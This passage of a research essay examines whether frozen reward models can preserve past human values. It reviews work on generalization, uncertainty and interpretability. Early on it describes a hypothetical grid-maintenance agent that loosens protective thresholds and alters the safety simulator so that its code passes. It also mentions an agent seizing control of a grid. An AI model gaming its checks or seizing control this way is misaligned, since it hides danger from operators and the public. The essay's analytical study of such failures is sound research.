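In all of these experiments, the optimized system only writes text, and the worst result is a bad answer. Someone might instead give the frozen scores to a capable agent as its goal, hoping it would run some part of the world as people of the period would have wished. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyze such agents mathematically. They consider objectives that score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them, explicitly including reward models fitted to human choices. They argue that a fixed objective of this kind tends to lead to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough.

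They illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. The agent is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages occur because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The score improves, but the risk of a disastrous blackout grows. The operator could forbid these two tricks, but there are too many others to forbid them all in advance.

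Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as a result whose value falls below a threshold set between the results of two kinds of agent. The first knows nothing about its surroundings or about people's wishes, so it is useless but nearly harmless. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network just falls over. The second pursues a goal unrelated to what people want but understands its surroundings very well, and this competence makes it dangerous because it may rearrange the world into something people would hate.

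Their main theorem says how much information about people's wishes the objective must contain to keep the agent's performance above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/a) × D

Here a is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that it could bring about any one particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with a probability of heads equal to the threshold and the other with a probability close to the value that an unrelated goal achieves. If the threshold is 0.5 and the second probability is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With that D, if a is at most one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits.

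The factor 1/a appears because the agent may be unable to achieve the first good outcome the objective identifies, so the objective must identify more good outcomes until the list includes an achievable one. By contrast, each comparison result carries at most one bit about the raters' preferences, so 100,000 comparisons carry at most 100,000 bits.

This calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem's assumptions are open to dispute. The theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent of the others, but what people say about one outcome can help predict how they value another. The base model's training text also contains a great deal of information about what people want, in addition to what the comparisons provide. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best possible plan for raising its score, which no existing system does in a complex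 environment.

Marklund and colleagues respond to the problem of independence with a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. The same formula applies, except that a is now the chance of achieving anything in a group. They argue that grouping may not help much, because if similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together, a whole group is no easier to reach than one of its members. This is plausible for narrow groups, but a group such as "the power stays on and nobody is hurt" might be achievable in almost any environment. Then a would be close to 1, and a few bits would be enough.

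They could reply that such a broad description must include outcomes people would hate, such as a grid that stays on because the agent has seized control of it, so the outcomes it covers are not all equally good. The force of the theorem therefore depends on how finely outcomes must be divided before everything in a group is equally good. Nobody has measured that, and chatbot raters have not sorted power grid outcomes into such groups.

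A frozen reward model best fits the assumption that the objective is complete before the agent learns about its environment. This is literally true of a frozen model but a simplification for most AI systems, because developers keep adjusting them. Every year, the environment the agent acts in differs more from the ones the frozen model's raters knew.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, replaces the harmless, ignorant agent with a simpler standard, which is what would happen if nobody deployed an agent. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than that, but not catastrophically. How catastrophic a result is depends on how much of the existing good state of the world the agent has undone. The researchers point out that people created some of this good state, while other parts, such as the oxygen in the air, suit people because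 they evolved with them. Raters who compare chatbot responses have no reason to mention oxygen. A reward model can therefore predict their choices very well and still contain little about the conditions they depend on most, and an agent pursuing its scores might disturb those conditions.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an agent can get better results than an ignorant agent even if its objective contains very little information about people's wishes, provided that something limits how hard it pursues that objective. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The law guarantees only that a suitable objective and limit exist, and it doesn't provide a way to find them for a given reward model.

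For agents without such limits, they suggest replacing the fixed objective with one that keeps learning. People could correct the agent as they watch it work, and the agent could ask them about outcomes it was unsure of and infer some of their wishes from its surroundings. An agent that starts from a frozen reward model could learn in all these ways, but the corrections would come from the people alive at the time. The more the agent relied on those corrections, the less it would act on the values of the earlier period.

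## What does the model say about cases its raters never judged?

A reward model gives a score to any text, including a string of random words or a question about a machine built after the raters finished their work. The score doesn't show that no rater judged such a case. *RewardUQ* (2026), which sets out a common framework for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, points out that standard ones give a single value without accounting for the uncertainty that comes from training on a small sample of language. Optimizing a language model against the scores can produce text the raters never saw. Someone who only consults the reward model will also submit such text, because the world has changed since the model was frozen.

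### Three ways a case can be new

Suppose the raters compared many resignation letters in English. A later reader might submit two resignation letters in French, which changes only the language. The reader might instead ask which of two ways to divide an inheritance is fairer. People of the period had opinions on that, but the data don't contain them because no rater compared anything about inheritance. Or the reader might ask whether a company may keep running a copy of a worker's mind after the worker resigns. The technology for that did not exist, so no rating project of the period, however large, could have collected judgments from people who had lived with it.

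A wrong score in any of these cases can arise because the learned reward is misspecified or because it generalizes wrongly to something new. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) illustrates both with household robots. In one example, a person shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, meaning that it should keep liquids away from electronics, but the robot learns to avoid laptops. The learned reward is misspecified because it fits everything the person showed but expresses the wrong rule. In the other example, the robot has correctly learned to value packing a paintbrush for an art class, but the reward function gives an arbitrary value to molding clay, which serves the same purpose and was not in its training data.

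A later reader who sees only a surprising score from a frozen model can't tell whether the model learned the wrong rule or has no relevant rule at all. Raters of the period could expose a misspecified reward by judging a few more cases, such as a glass of water or a dry book near a laptop. They could also judge molding clay, but they could not give an informed judgment about something that did not yet exist.

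### How much accuracy falls on unfamiliar text

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), concludes that many reward models still generalize unreliably. Its first example is a model that agreed with raters 72.3% of the time on familiar text. That figure comes from *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, in which LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a single OpenAssistant reward model on human comparisons of summaries. They used software to translate the original posts, the summaries, or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results.

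| Post | Summaries | Agreement with raters | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Translation changes little about which summary is better, so a model that had learned what the raters valued should lose little accuracy. On translated summaries, this model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7%, where guessing would score 50%, though mistakes by the translation software may account for some of the drop. (The 65.7% comes from translation in the original paper, but Liu and colleagues attribute it to random word changes.) The last column shows how far the model's predicted probabilities were from its success rate. If predictions made with 80% confidence are right 60% of the time, the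 gap is 20 points.

In a separate experiment, LeVine and colleagues garbled words at random, gradually increasing the share of changed words. When the summaries were slightly garbled, accuracy fell faster than confidence. Confidence caught up only when the text was nearly nonsense, so the scores were most misleading for text that was only somewhat unfamiliar. Garbling the posts had much less effect. Even completely random posts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model's score depended largely on the summary itself. If a frozen model works this way, its score for an answer about copied minds may mostly reflect how well the answer is written.

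This was one older model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained reward models from three base models on each of three datasets, then tested them on both the training dataset's own test cases and other datasets. Agreement was between 3.4 and 14.2 percentage points lower on the other datasets. Some datasets are harder to predict than others, so comparing models on the same test is more informative. The table does this for the smallest base model, Gemma with 2 billion parameters. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

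| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic's dialogues | Tested on Chatbot Arena | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | 70.4% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.2% | 74.1% | 66.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 58.0% | 74.4% | 77.7% |

The model trained on Chatbot Arena did barely better than guessing on Anthropic's dialogues. A likely reason is that many of the Anthropic comparisons are about which response is more harmful, which Arena users seldom considered. In the middle column, a model trained on GPT-4's judgments predicted the Arena users' choices as well as a model trained on those users' own choices, perhaps because UltraFeedback has about 15 times as many comparisons. High accuracy on a group's choices therefore doesn't show that a model learned from that group.

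Lin and colleagues also tested language models trained directly on comparisons. These can be used as reward models by measuring how much training raised the probability of each response. On unfamiliar data, they were less accurate than ordinary reward models by an average of 3 points and a maximum of 7. Liu and colleagues cite the 7-point figure, which is the difference between the two kinds of model, not the total accuracy lost on unfamiliar text.

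There is less evidence on new subject matter. Liu and colleagues describe a reward model trained to check steps in mathematical solutions that carried over fairly well to physics and chemistry but much less well to psychology and history. Questions of value are probably more like questions in history than problems in algebra.

*Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested reward models on 69 changes of distribution, in which the test material differed from the training material. The models did remarkably well even on extreme changes, partly because they tended to favour text that a language model can easily predict. Good answers are often predictable, so this works across many subjects, but it fails when the better answer is the less predictable one. On six of 15 changes designed to expose specific failures, the methods tested for improving generalization did no better than guessing.

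### Newer benchmarks

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, have become harder. The first widely used one for reward models, *RewardBench* (2024), tests whether a model scores a chosen response above a rejected one in chat, reasoning and safety. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), uses new human prompts because most benchmarks reuse prompts from other tests. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases on factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties, and every case except the ties has one chosen response and three rejected ones.

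The change of format alone could explain much of the fall. A model that picks the better of two responses 90% of the time, with independent errors, would rank the best response above all three rejected ones only 73% of the time (0.9³). RewardBench 2 also mostly tests correctness. A model can score well by knowing facts and mathematics, so a high score is weak evidence that it captures what a particular group of people valued.

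*RMGAP* (2026) comes closer to that by testing whether reward models can follow different preferences. Each of its 1,097 cases has four responses that are equally correct but differ in style. The best of 24 recent reward models scored 70% on pairs and 49% when choosing among all four responses, where guessing would give 25%. Recent reward models therefore often fail to adjust even to familiar preferences, such as those about style.

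### Searching for failures before the freeze

A developer could look for such errors while the raters are still available. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, find them using the reward model's scores. They start with a language model that already writes the kind of responses raters prefer. At each step it proposes its most likely next tokens, and the method picks one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. This should produce a good response with a low score. To find bad responses with high scores, they start with a language model trained on reversed comparisons and pick tokens that raise the score.

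They applied this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model predicted most confidently, since such pairs strongly influence what it learns. A rewritten response counted as a failure if it reversed the order of the pair, for example if the new version of the preferred response scored below the rejected one. They added the failures, correctly ordered, to the training data and retrained the reward model. On two datasets about helpful and harmless behaviour, the retrained models were on average less affected by padding, capital letters, repetition and misspelled harmful words, and about as accurate as before on ordinary pairs.

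Guided search found good responses with bad scores more effectively than making random changes or asking a language model to vary particular features. But it can only find an error where someone already knows which response is better. Pathmanathan and Huang relied on the language models that wrote the text for that judgment, with Gemini and GPT-4 as a check, and they suggest that human raters could do this instead. A record of human judgments would require those raters, but nobody can supply the right answer for a technology that people have not yet encountered.

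### Tests on later feedback

The most direct test of a frozen model would be to train it on one year's judgments and compare its scores with judgments collected several years later. No such test has been found, but Lin and colleagues' results include a small, unintended comparison across time. A model trained on Anthropic's dialogues, released in 2022, agreed with 67.4% of the Arena choices made from April to June 2023, while a model trained on Arena data agreed with 74.1%. The raters, prompts and chatbots also changed, so the difference can't be attributed to the passage of time.

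In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed the same people, but for two weeks at most. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose who should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including years on the waiting list, dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the details in a new order. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

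On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6 to 20% of the time, and more often for difficult pairs. Some seemed to simplify their reasoning over the sessions by considering fewer details. Others varied in ways that could reflect attention or the time of day. Simple models trained on people's answers made more errors for inconsistent people, and those errors increased over time. A frozen model's disagreement with later feedback could therefore come partly from noise already present in the original judgments, and researchers would have to measure that noise before calling the rest a change in values.

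*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) offers a way to represent real change. It adds the date of each judgment as a third input to the reward function, alongside the prompt and response, and gives recent judgments more weight because the goal is to match present preferences. With dated comparisons, a developer could use such a function to separate the early years of the period from the late ones, but it would still have no data from after the freeze.

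### Questions about technologies that came later

Someone looking for a fixed reference might choose the values people held just before very powerful AI arrived, perhaps in the late 2020s, because that period left a huge amount of text, video and other evidence about them. A serious objection is that people develop their values about something partly by living with it. In the 2020s, hardly anyone had experience of engineering a child's mind, merging a body with machines, or uploading (running a person as software). Most people had no settled view of these things, and the views they did have were naive. Later generations may have to decide such questions every day, and the opinions of people who never faced them would not be informative or worth following.

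On this view, the record gets worse with age even if it is perfectly preserved. In the first years after the freeze, most questions still concern matters the raters knew, but as technology advances, more of the important ones concern matters they didn't. Very rapid progress would speed this up. For the same reason, going back further to find values that technology had not touched wouldn't work, since hunter-gatherers would have even less to offer on most modern questions. Averaging values over a longer period wouldn't solve the problem either, because it only makes the reference change more slowly.

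Even naive opinions can be worth recording. Historians learn from the naive predictions people once made about electricity, and naive opinions about mind uploading would tell a later reader something about the 2020s. A developer could ask raters such questions before freezing the model and label the answers as guesses. But if nobody asked them, the model's score doesn't record their opinion. It comes from whatever resemblances the network has learned between the case and other text, including what the base model learned from science fiction.

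People of the 2020s had values that apply to new situations. They knew what it was to break a promise, cause pain or act without someone's consent. If an uploaded mind can suffer, those values are relevant to how people should treat it, but they are hard to apply. The raters may have condemned killing and seen nothing wrong with closing a program. Their comparisons do not settle which of these switching off a copied mind more closely resembles, which is what a later reader wants to know.

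Even ordinary questions can change meaning. In the 2020s, the prompt "Should I tell my late father about the wedding?" is about grief, and raters might have preferred a gentle answer about visiting the grave. If the dead can live on as software, it may be a practical question about a phone call. The frozen model still scores answers to it the same way, because the words are the same and nothing in the text marks the case as new.

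### Can the model signal that it doesn't know?

A reward model would mislead people less if its unreliable scores came with a warning. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) built one that estimates two kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from variation in human preferences, which the model represents by outputting an average and a spread for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, instead of a single score. The second comes from gaps in what the model has learned. They estimated it by training three versions with different random seeds and measuring how far apart their scores were. A developer can then discard or penalize scores with high uncertainty.

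A record needs to distinguish cases where the raters disagreed from cases they were never asked about. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually hard in practice. They also tried the model on multiplications of large random numbers, which were unlikely to be in its training data. According to Liu and colleagues, the scores varied much more than on familiar material. That is encouraging, but a question about uploading can look much like an ordinary conversation, unlike a page of long multiplication.

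*RewardUQ* uses upper and lower limits for each score. Suppose response A's score lies between 1 and 3, and response B's between 0 and 2. The gap could be anything from −1 to 3, so the chance that a rater prefers A could be anything from 27% to 95%. Since that range includes 50%, a cautious system would abstain from predicting which response the raters would have preferred.

How useful this is depends on how reliably the warning appears. LeVine and colleagues tried a simple detector that uses only the reward model's two scores for a pair:

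S = −log(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Low scores give a high S, which is supposed to indicate unfamiliar text. Given one pair with translated summaries and one familiar pair, the detector ranked the translated pair as less familiar about 73% of the time. With translated posts and familiar summaries, the figure was only 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The formula may contribute to these errors because S depends on the constant that the raters' comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt.

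Measuring how much several models disagree about score gaps avoids this problem. But Lou and colleagues' three models all started from the same trained reward model, so they could easily share its errors. The models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles were more varied, but they still agreed on wrong answers far from the training data.

Someone also has to check the estimates. For familiar subjects, a developer can check whether raters choose A about 80% of the time when the model predicts 80%. This isn't possible for technologies that appear after the freeze, because raters from the period never judged them. A developer could simulate this case by leaving a whole subject, or the last year of feedback, out of training and testing whether the model's uncertainty rises on the omitted material. Passing that test would justify some trust in the warnings about missing subjects. It would not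 help with the question about the late father, because no method that looks only at the text can detect that the world it refers to has changed.

The objection about later technology would still hold for a model that abstained perfectly. The model would no longer mislead anyone about uploading, but it would become less useful as more questions came to depend on things its raters had never known.

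### Reward models that reason before scoring

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they judge. This could help with new cases, because the model can work out what a case involves instead of relying on its resemblance to old ones. Liu and colleagues compare such models with ordinary ones built on the same base. On one set of physics questions outside the training distribution, the reasoning model helped choose a correct solution about 73% of the time, and the ordinary model about 64%. *Think-RM* (2025) reports that, on unfamiliar benchmarks, models with longer reasoning outperformed those with shorter, more structured reasoning by more than 10% on difficult chat questions and 12% on mathematics.

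The benefit is less certain for preferences. *RMGAP* found that reasoning models had to trade accuracy against consistency, while models that output only a score balanced the two best. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) reports that a reasoning model chose almost at random on unfamiliar prompts about images. A sensible explanation also does not guarantee that the verdict follows from it, and the paper checks how often a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning.

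Even when the reasoning is good, much of it doesn't come from the raters. *RM-R1* (2025) first trains a language model on reasoning written by other models, and only then uses preference labels to reward it for reaching the right verdict. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) supplies the standards in an instruction to consider helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and level of detail, and to ignore length. The raters' choices can affect which arguments are rewarded in training, but the arguments themselves come from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also found that language models that solve problems better usually judge solutions better, which suggests that much of the skill at judging comes from the base model.

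Going beyond the raters' judgments does no harm on some questions. If the raters wanted correct arithmetic and the model detects a mistake they would have missed, it is applying their standard more accurately. A question about copied minds is different because the model's score depends on which of their standards it applies.

Amin and colleagues' robot shows the difficulty on a small scale. Their method leaves the learned reward function unchanged. A language model infers the purpose behind a person's demonstrations and matches each new object to a familiar one that serves the same purpose. The old reward function then scores the familiar object. If the purpose is "pack art supplies", the method treats molding clay as a paintbrush, and the robot packs it. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or name. But packing a paintbrush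 also fits the purpose "set aside painting supplies", which would exclude the clay, though the person can say which purpose they meant.

A later institution could treat a frozen reward model in the same way, by having a language model restate a question about uploading in terms the raters knew. The answer might depend on whether the question was restated as one about ending a life or one about closing a program. The reward model's weights would be the same in both cases, so the choice of restatement would decide the result. That choice is the language model's extrapolation unless the raters left some evidence of which comparison they would have accepted. Written reasoning at least lets a reader find and dispute the step that introduces the comparison, which is impossible with a bare score.

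## Can anyone read from the weights what the raters valued?

Someone in 2070 could submit the two resignation letters and see that the courteous one scores higher, but most reward models give no reason for a score. The reasons matter for new questions, because a preference for kindness and a preference for short texts can lead to different answers. A researcher could ask the raters before the freeze, but a later reader can only look for the reasons in the file.

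Collecting more scores only partly reveals what the raters valued. Exhaustive token search ranks every one-word answer but doesn't explain the ranking. Rewriting responses to change a single feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, tests one possible reason at a time. But somebody has to think of the reason first, and a reader from another century may not think of the ones that mattered to the raters. Looking inside the network might reveal reasons that nobody thought to test.

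### Splitting the score into contributions

The easiest step to inspect is the last one, the head's weighted sum of the numbers in the network's final internal state h:

r = w · h + b

The dot product w · h is that weighted sum, with w as the list of weights, and b is a constant that doesn't affect comparisons. The state h is also a sum, because each layer of the network adds its output to the state it receives. Apart from a rescaling step at the end, the score therefore splits exactly into one contribution from each component. Suppose w is (2, −1), and one component adds (3, 1) to the state while another adds (1, 4). The first contributes 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 points and the second contributes 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2 points, for a total of 3.

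In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) presents a software library that does this calculation and applies it to two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with 8 billion parameters. Both models have 32 layers, and each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other words, and a feed-forward component, which processes the result. Nadaf ran about 695 comparisons on each model. The last feed-forward component was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 comparisons on helpfulness, safety and correctness. In Skywork, the gap between the two responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. A reader could conclude from these results that the model forms its preferences near the last layer, and look for the raters' values there.

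Nadaf then used activation patching to test whether the score depended on the components that contributed most to it. This method runs the network on the preferred response but replaces one component's output with its output for the rejected response. The more the score changes, the more it depends on that component. In one comparison on helpfulness, the last three feed-forward components of Skywork contributed the most, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but replacing them barely changed the score. Replacing the first feed-forward component changed it by 30.31 points.

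The table gives the rank correlation between the size of each component's contribution and the size of the change when Nadaf replaced that component. A value of 1 means the two measures rank the 64 components in the same order, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

| Subject of the comparison | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
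| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Each figure above the means comes from a single comparison, so the means rest on six tests, not on the 695 comparisons per model. Patching all 64 components takes about half an hour per comparison, while calculating the contributions takes about ten seconds. A larger sample could well give different averages. But in all six tests, contributions were a poor guide to which components mattered, so they aren't reliable without checking.

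The two measures disagree because the contributions add up to the score but don't show what it would have been if one component had behaved differently. A late component may repeat information that also reaches the head by other routes, so replacing it changes little. Replacing a component in the first layer can have a large effect because all the later layers build on that layer. Patching can also mislead, since it can put the network into a state that no real text would produce. Even a large effect in the first layer reveals little about values, because early layers mostly handle individual words.

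Inspecting the weights can suggest which part of the network holds, for example, the raters' preference for courtesy. To support that claim, a researcher has to change that part and see whether the scores change as expected.

Components are also too coarse to correspond to values, so Nadaf looked for directions in the internal state that represent single concepts. The library finds a direction by comparing the network's states for contrasting texts, such as confident and unconfident ones. It then measures how closely the direction lines up with w using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In Skywork, all six concepts raised the score, with cosines ranging from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement. The cosine for confidence was 0.261, so the model appeared to reward both confidence and hedging, which are close to opposites. Perhaps the six directions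 share something unrelated to their labels.

Nadaf also added varying amounts of each direction to the network's state and found that Skywork's score rose linearly with the amount added. This intervention adds less evidence than it seems to, because the slope of the line is about 2.9 times the cosine for all six concepts. The dot product alone would give that result if the added direction reached the head almost unchanged, whatever the direction stood for.

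### Breaking the internal state into features

Sparse autoencoders look for concepts without anyone naming them in advance. A network may represent many more concepts than its state has numbers, so each number takes part in many concepts. An autoencoder has an encoder that turns the state into a much longer list of feature activities, most of them zero, and a decoder that rebuilds the state by adding up one fixed direction for each active feature. Training makes the rebuilt state as close as possible to the original while allowing only a few features to be active at once. If z_i is the activity of feature i and d_i is its direction, the score becomes approximately

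r ≈ Σ z_i (w · d_i) + constant

The quantity in brackets is the number of points that feature i adds per unit of activity. To find out what the feature means, researchers usually collect texts that activate it and have a language model describe what the texts have in common.

Without further assumptions, an autoencoder trained to rebuild the state can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. If all the courteous letters were also short, the autoencoder could represent courtesy and brevity as one feature.

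In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built the features into the reward model itself, a design they call SARM. They trained an autoencoder on a Llama model's internal states while it processed about a billion tokens of general web text. They used only the state at the end of each sentence, hoping to capture what a passage is about instead of single words. Then they removed the upper half of the language model, attached the encoder and a new head, and trained the combined model on about 80,000 comparisons. During this stage they kept the encoder fixed and let the head and the layers below the encoder change. The resulting score is an exact weighted sum of features.

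The largest version, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. A conventional reward model with 7.5 billion parameters scored 71.8, so making a model easier to inspect doesn't have to make it less accurate. When the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. The trained features evidently help predict preferences, though this doesn't show that the descriptions of those features are right.

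Some of the descriptions look doubtful. GPT-4o described one feature with a positive weight as relating to communication, privacy and ethical considerations. One of the three example texts warns against asking for sensitive information by email, which fits, but another is a stock closing line that invites further questions. A later reader who saw only the description would infer that the raters valued ethics, when the model may partly be rewarding a polite ending.

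Zhang and colleagues also edited one feature. They chose the one most strongly associated with preferred responses in a set of safety comparisons and multiplied its weight in the head by a constant. Scores for safe responses to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed. Because the score is a weighted sum, raising a weight necessarily raises the score of any text in which the feature is active. The test therefore shows only that this feature was active mainly in safe responses to safety prompts, as it should have been.

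A developer planning an archive could choose this design, but it doesn't help interpret a conventional reward model that is already frozen. Even in SARM, the features come from a base model and web text, before any comparisons. The raters' choices mostly determine how much each feature counts. If the raters cared about a distinction the autoencoder never picked up, their choices can only appear as weights on other features.

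### Reading a finished reward model

A later reader would be in a position closer to that of Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, who started from finished reward models. They had trained these, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 comparisons concerning safety. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the reward models' internal states. To find the features related to safety, they added up each feature's activity over all the chosen responses and all the rejected ones, and calculated

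s = (chosen − rejected) / (chosen + rejected + C)

where C is the average total activity of a feature, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. If a feature's activity totals 900 in the chosen responses and 100 in the rejected ones, and C is 500, then s is 800/1,500, or 0.53. GPT-4o rated the features with the most extreme values for relevance to safety, and the 32 that received the top rating became the model's safety features.

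People who rated 500 randomly chosen features gave the same rating as GPT-4o for more than 80% of them and never differed by more than two points on the five-point scale. But they were rating relevance, and a feature can be relevant to safety without its description being accurate. The highest-ranked feature is described as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its s is positive (0.59), which means it was more active in the safer responses that the raters chose. A reader who relied on the description and the sign would conclude that the raters liked harmful content. The feature may instead respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals that name what they refuse.

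To test the features, Shi and colleagues used them to choose which comparisons to change or remove, and trained new reward models on the result. Removing the 4% of comparisons that contributed least to safety, according to the features, raised the larger model's score on a safety test from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing a random 4% lowered it to 94.3. The features therefore track something in the comparisons that affects what a reward model learns about safety. But the test doesn't show that editing those features in the original model would change its scores as expected. Both the test and the calculation of s also require the original comparisons, so someone with only the weights could do neither.

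### Whether the same features come back

A reading of the weights is hard to trust if a second attempt gives a different result. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the random seed. In one case, with about 131,000 features, two runs shared only 30% of them. They conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the network's internal states rather than a complete list of the concepts it uses.

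Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that more data helps. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared the features with those from a run on 500 million. They searched for each feature's best counterpart in the large run twice, once by encoder and once by decoder. The table shows how often both searches gave the same counterpart, and how often the two features also had cosines above 0.7. All figures are for a small Gemma language model. BatchTopK and ReLU are two types of autoencoder.

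| Tokens | Same counterpart, BatchTopK | Closely aligned, BatchTopK | Closely aligned, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt the network's states nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the individual features would be found again. Even when a feature has a counterpart, the two can have different descriptions. In one pair with moderate alignment, the first feature was described as being about medical topics, particularly cancer and other diseases, and the second as being about mathematical expressions and code.

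These runs used different amounts of data, so they don't directly measure what happens when someone repeats the same run. They also used language models, not reward models. Nobody knows how stable a reward model's features are, though there is little reason to expect them to be much more stable than a language model's.

The features that don't reappear from run to run may matter less than one would expect from how many there are. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the network's states and preserve its predictions. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text, but together they occupy a region of the internal state that does reappear. Each run divides that region into features differently, much as one field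 can be measured along north–south and east–west lines or along its two diagonals.

Two autoencoder runs can both reconstruct the model's state well enough but divide it into different features, and the division affects what we can conclude about the raters' values. One run might have separate features for courtesy and brevity, while another has one for short, polite letters and one for long, friendly ones. The first set would be evidence that the raters valued courtesy for its own sake, but the second would not. A careful researcher would train several autoencoders and report only the features that recur across them, or describe the region as a whole and accept a vaguer answer.

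### When people can correct the reading

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method for putting a model's inferences about a person's preferences into ordinary language, so that the person can correct them. The method fits a small preference model to one person's choices rather than interpreting an existing reward model. A fixed language model represents each text as 4,096 numbers, and a few choices can't determine so many weights. For example, a student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, but the choice fits a preference for names early in the alphabet equally well.

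To rule out such explanations, the researchers had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condense them into about ten named dimensions. For moral dilemmas, these included privacy, social harmony and adherence to tradition. The language model then judged which of two options ranked higher on each dimension. The researchers used regression on these judgments to find a direction in the text representation for each dimension. A model of a person's preferences then needs only about ten weights, one for each named dimension.

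In one experiment, 450 people made 20 choices each between actions in moral dilemmas, and in another, 449 people chose between films. Each experiment had three groups of about 150. The first group only made choices, and the researchers compared the named dimensions with the same number of random ones. The other two groups also saw the model's inferences after each choice and could correct them. For these groups, the researchers compared the model with one that used the same dimensions but ignored the corrections.

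| What was added | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| People keep or remove each stated inference | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| People adjust each inference on a five-level scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The figures are changes in the percentage of held-out choices that the model predicted correctly. Named dimensions clearly help, and corrections usually add something, especially when the model has seen few choices. The exception was a test in which people could keep or remove inferences about their taste in films. Their corrections did not improve the model's predictions, but they still preferred the corrected summary of their tastes to the uncorrected one. People can therefore endorse a description of their own preferences that is no better at predicting what they choose. A later reader who finds a description of the raters' values convincing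 has even less reason to trust that impression, because the description is of somebody else.

The experiments with people covered only dilemmas and films. The researchers also applied the first part of the method to chatbot responses. Fifteen dimensions captured about 6% of the variation between those responses, whereas ten dimensions captured 15% in the moral dilemmas. Much of the uncaptured variation may not matter to anyone's preferences, but short lists of named qualities seem to fit conversation less well. Only the raters themselves could supply the corrections, so a developer would have to collect them before freezing the model.

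### Reading the comparisons instead

Anyone who still has the comparisons can look for the raters' reasons in them without examining the reward model. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to compress a dataset of comparisons into a few written principles, which they call a constitution. A language model reads each pair with the recorded choice and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how often each would have led to the recorded choice. The best ones form the constitution. The researchers then test the constitution by having a language model use it to predict choices the model has not seen.

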